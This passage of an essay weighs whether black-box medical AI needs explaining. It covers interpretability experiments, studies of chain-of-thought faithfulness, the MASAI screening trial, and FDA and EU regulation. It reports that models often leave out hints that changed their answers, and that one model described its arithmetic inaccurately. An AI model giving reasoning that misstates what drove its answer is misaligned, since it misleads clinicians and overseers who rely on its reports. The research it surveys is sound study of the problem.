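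The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and blood pressure of 162/98, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances". The question didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's features for it became active, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented. This experiment is the strongest support for the claim that AI is easier to inspect, because nobody can remove one idea from a doctor's mind to see whether her diagnosis changes.

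The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another determined that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. People in the choice-blindness experiments also gave false accounts, but those experimenters knew only that the stated reason couldn't be right, whereas the researchers studying the model could see much of how it had reached its answer.

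Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The preeclampsia case had textbook symptoms, and they warn against using it to justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. Rudin's objection also applies here, because the substitute network reproduces the original imperfectly. Researchers can check the substitute by suppressing features in the original.

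### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Doctors who use a language model will rarely see such a map. They may see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint when it changed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

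In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) tested 12 newer models with publicly available weights on 498 general and scientific questions and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 53.9% for hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with people. A doctor who types in her own suspicion might therefore get it back with a list of reasons that look independent of it. In a simple keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss them.

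These tests may exaggerate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can indeed omit one cause and still describe others correctly. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

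There is less evidence on medical questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam collection and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. This may be because a correct answer can come from recall. For example, a student who has memorized that sudden confusion in an elderly patient usually means delirium can answer correctly without using the reasons she then writes down.

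*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness "the clearest gap" in how researchers evaluate such reasoning. It describes a test in which Afolabi and colleagues delete one step of a model's medical reasoning at a time and count the step as a cause of the answer only if the answer changes. This test is strict, since a doctor with three good reasons for a diagnosis would not change the diagnosis after losing one of them.

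Many developers trust a model's written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues found that the central claims of 14 out of 35 recent papers on medical AI depended on this reasoning accurately describing how the model worked.

### Pande's debugging tools

Pande was right when he forecast debugging tools in 2018. One such tool, LIME, was already two years old, and researchers have since built others that reveal far more. He was also partly right that people would need AI to understand AI, since the map of Claude's internal steps depends on a second network.

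The tools have made AI more transparent than a mind only for some people and some questions. A developer with the weights and plenty of time can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a doctor. A doctor using a commercial product typically gets a score, a saliency map or a few paragraphs of reasons, and she may have no way to find out how faithful they are for patients like hers. The manufacturer may also keep the model secret, and Rudin counts a secret model as a black box however simple it is, because outsiders can't inspect it.

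## Whether medicine's trust in doctors carries over to software

Pande's argument assumes that medicine rightly relies on diagnoses doctors can't fully explain (premise 2) and that AI should not be faulted for failing a standard that doctors also fail (premise 4). Both premises depend on why people trust doctors.

Pande defends unexplained AI by arguing that patients already accept doctors' intuition without a full explanation, but he also faults that intuition for resting on "limited data". If that is a serious weakness, patients' tolerance of intuition is a poor reason for them to accept unexplained software too. He could consistently answer that doctors' hunches have mostly served patients well, and that AI will do better because it has more data. But that answer makes success the reason for trust, so a hospital would need to see a program's results before relying on it.

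### The institutions around a doctor

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects that comparisons like Pande's leave out the institutions that check an individual mind. A doctor has passed exams, and a licensing board can end her career. Colleagues read her notes, her patients can ask for a second opinion, and a court can make her account for a decision that went badly. On this view, medicine has accepted unexplained judgment only from people whom others could question and overrule.

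Maclure concludes that the law should require organizations that automate decisions affecting people's well-being, rights or opportunities to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. He bases this on public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that those who hold power over others must justify its use with reasons that people of different beliefs could accept.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that an explanation need not come from the person who made the decision, because others can sometimes find it in the habits and norms around that person. If the doctors on a ward routinely take women's chest pain less seriously than men's, an investigator who knows about that prejudice can look for it, even if no doctor mentions it. The investigator could also compare a program's results for men and women, but would have less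 idea of what else to look for.

Suppose two doctors each miss 10% of cancers, independently of each other. Both will miss the same cancer only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time, so a second opinion would catch most of the cancers the first doctor missed. If a program also misses 10% but always gives the same answer for the same scan, running it a second time won't catch any more.

Real doctors gain less than this, because their errors are partly correlated. Some tumors are so faint that almost anyone would overlook them, and doctors learn from the same textbooks. If the second doctor missed 40% of the cancers that the first had missed, the pair would miss 4%. Two doctors looking for cancer will also raise more false alarms than one.

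A hospital can get around the problem by having a doctor check the program, or by buying a second program that makes different mistakes. Maclure's objection therefore shows that premise 2 is true of doctors partly because of safeguards that someone would have to build again for software, not that software must remain unchecked.

### Testing and review in place of explanation

The legal scholar Michael Da Silva accepts that institutions matter, but he thinks they can do their job without explanations of how software works. He notes that before a new medical tool reaches patients, an ethics board reviews the research, a regulator examines safety and effectiveness, and a public health system may study whether the tool is worth paying for. Doctors who use it have to follow professional guidelines, and patients can sue them for careless treatment. These steps produce reasons for using the tool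 and chances to challenge it, which he thinks is all that public reason requires. Similarly, informed consent requires a psychiatrist to tell a patient about the risks of lithium but not how it acts on the brain.

Da Silva imagines a tool that has performed well for years on many kinds of patients, and whose advice leads to better health than the average doctor's. A post hoc explanation then gives a bizarre account of what the tool relies on. He would investigate further but keep the tool in use. His conclusion depends largely on the assumption that patients do better when doctors follow the tool's advice. The pneumonia networks were accurate too, but following their predictions could have killed asthma patients.

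He mainly defends lower-risk tools, and he concedes that critics often find regulators' standards of evidence too low and that some tools escape review. He and his collaborators want stronger evidence before a tool goes on sale and regular outside audits afterward. His reply to Maclure therefore works for software that has been through a demanding review, which is a much smaller category than medical AI.

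Even a good review settles only whether doctors should use the tool. A patient who thinks the tool got her case wrong learns little from its average accuracy, because she wants to know whether her case is an exception. She may need a doctor to examine her again, so the institutions Maclure describes remain useful even if Da Silva is right.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Some drugs are a better precedent for black-box AI than intuition is, though Pande overlooked them. Doctors know that they don't understand how these drugs work and prescribe them on the evidence that they help. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Alex John London, a philosopher who writes on medical ethics, used both examples in 2019 to defend black-box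 AI.

London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took them were getting cancer and dying more often than those who took neither.

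He concludes that validation matters more than explanation where medicine knows little about causes. Choosing a less accurate program because it is simpler leaves some patients undiagnosed. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the missed diagnoses.

His alternative resembles drug regulation. Regulators would approve a program for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers would test it on data from varied settings, then run trials comparing it with current care on results that matter to patients. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterward, because their patients and practices change.

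Berjon makes a similar proposal, but more reluctantly. He wants people to treat black-box decisions as unacceptable wherever possible, but allows that some programs may be valuable enough to use anyway. He says developers should test those "no less thoroughly than drugs". He calls clinical trials a way of making black-box decisions acceptably safe, and argues that if software can stand in for a brain, it needs equivalent safeguards.

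The comparison with drugs has limits. A lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, but a program may become less accurate with a different scanner, different patients or a software update, so a single trial is weaker evidence of how well it will work elsewhere or later. A colleague can check that a patient has bipolar disorder before she takes lithium, but if a black box makes the diagnosis, there may be no such step to check. Still, the drug precedent supports premise 2 better than intuition does, although it justifies trusting only software that has passed comparable tests.

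### Accuracy and patients' health

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard use London's phrase against him, arguing that always putting accuracy first could also be a "lethal prejudice", because an accurate program helps patients only if doctors respond to it well.

Doctors may ignore a program they can't understand. Research on algorithm aversion has found that people reject a program's advice even after watching it perform well, and that they are more likely to do so if they are experts or if the program seems opaque. A less accurate program that doctors listen to might therefore save more lives than a better one they ignore. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* similarly argues that accurate but opaque systems can make the final decisions worse.

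Doctors also differ in what they want from software. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted AI to be as accurate as possible, but others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. For the second group, knowing why the software had picked an area could matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

These are good reasons not to judge a program by its accuracy alone. They are weaker reasons to prefer interpretable models, since explanations can also mislead doctors or persuade them too easily. Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban black boxes, and London already asks for trials that measure effects on patients. If doctors in such a trial ignore the program, the results will be disappointing however accurate the program is. The two sides disagree mostly about what such trials will show.

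### A trial in breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden is one of the largest tests of this kind. Two radiologists there normally read each mammogram, so the trial compared AI with an existing system of second opinions. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

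Hernström and colleagues reported the results in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the other group. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients, because some would never have caused harm. A follow-up in The Lancet in January 2026 therefore counted the cancers found between screenings, many of which are fast-growing. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was not clearly worse, and the result met that standard.

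This is the sort of evidence London wants, and nobody had to explain the network's inner workings to get it. But the trial tested the software with radiologists, who made the final decisions and could see which areas it had marked. The trial therefore can't show that the software would be safe on its own, and it hasn't shown that fewer women die.

### What American regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including a good deal of software. Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for the exemption. The software has to meet all of them:

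1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, finished test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct her judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

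Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

The fourth condition comes closest to requiring an explanation, but no one has to decipher a network's weights to meet it. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, along with the relevant facts about the patient. In one of its examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics suggests what to do after a mammogram. The program fails the condition because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble her own patients, or which variables most influenced the advice.

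Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a doctor who has minutes to act can't review much. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

These rules partly contradict premise 4. Software that doctors can't review comes under federal oversight, while a doctor doesn't need federal review of each hunch she can't explain. That difference is reasonable if licensing and colleagues already provide some oversight of the doctor. But the rules don't support a general ban on black boxes, because the FDA can accept evidence that a device is safe and effective even if nobody can fully explain it.

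Only some of the software in Pande's medical examples counts as a medical device. A program that judges from a picture whether a skin lesion is malignant is a device, however well its output is explained, because it analyzes a medical image. Detecting early cancer from blood usually involves reading fragments of DNA, and software that searches genetic sequences for mutations is also a device. A program that uses a finished laboratory result, such as a potassium level, can still be exempt if it meets the other conditions. These conditions don't apply to Pande's search for compounds that might extend healthy life, because it doesn't involve decisions about a patient's care.

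The FDA is more lenient with some tools for predicting heart disease. It describes one that estimates a patient's future risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains that this tool meets every condition except the third, because it gives one answer instead of several options. The agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules against such tools when only one answer is clinically appropriate. It would enforce them if the same tool predicted a heart attack within the next 24 hours, or used genetic variants with no established relevance.

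This leniency is new. According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the previous guidance exempted only software that offered a list of options, and critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even when medical guidelines pointed to a single option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nonetheless concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move toward deregulation. A tool that gives a single answer must still let doctors review the basis for that answer.

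The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI, including language models that write out their reasons. In August it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's plan to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much a wrong answer would matter. Neither measure depends on how well anyone can explain the device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have raised concerns about the agency's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

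### European rules

European law gives individuals a stronger claim to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions about them. Berjon welcomed the rule in 2018 because it requires an explanation that people can use, rather than a programmer's debugging tools.

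A phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the person was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be. A developer can often work that out for a black box by changing the inputs, without understanding the weights.

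The right covers fully automated decisions that have serious effects. If a doctor treats software as one source among several and makes up her own mind, her decision will often fall outside the right, but it may be covered if she leans heavily on the software's answer.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, applies to the makers and users of AI. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification. Makers must design such systems so that users can interpret the output and a person can oversee the system, but the Act doesn't require them to use an interpretable model. These duties were originally due to take effect for medical devices on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest.
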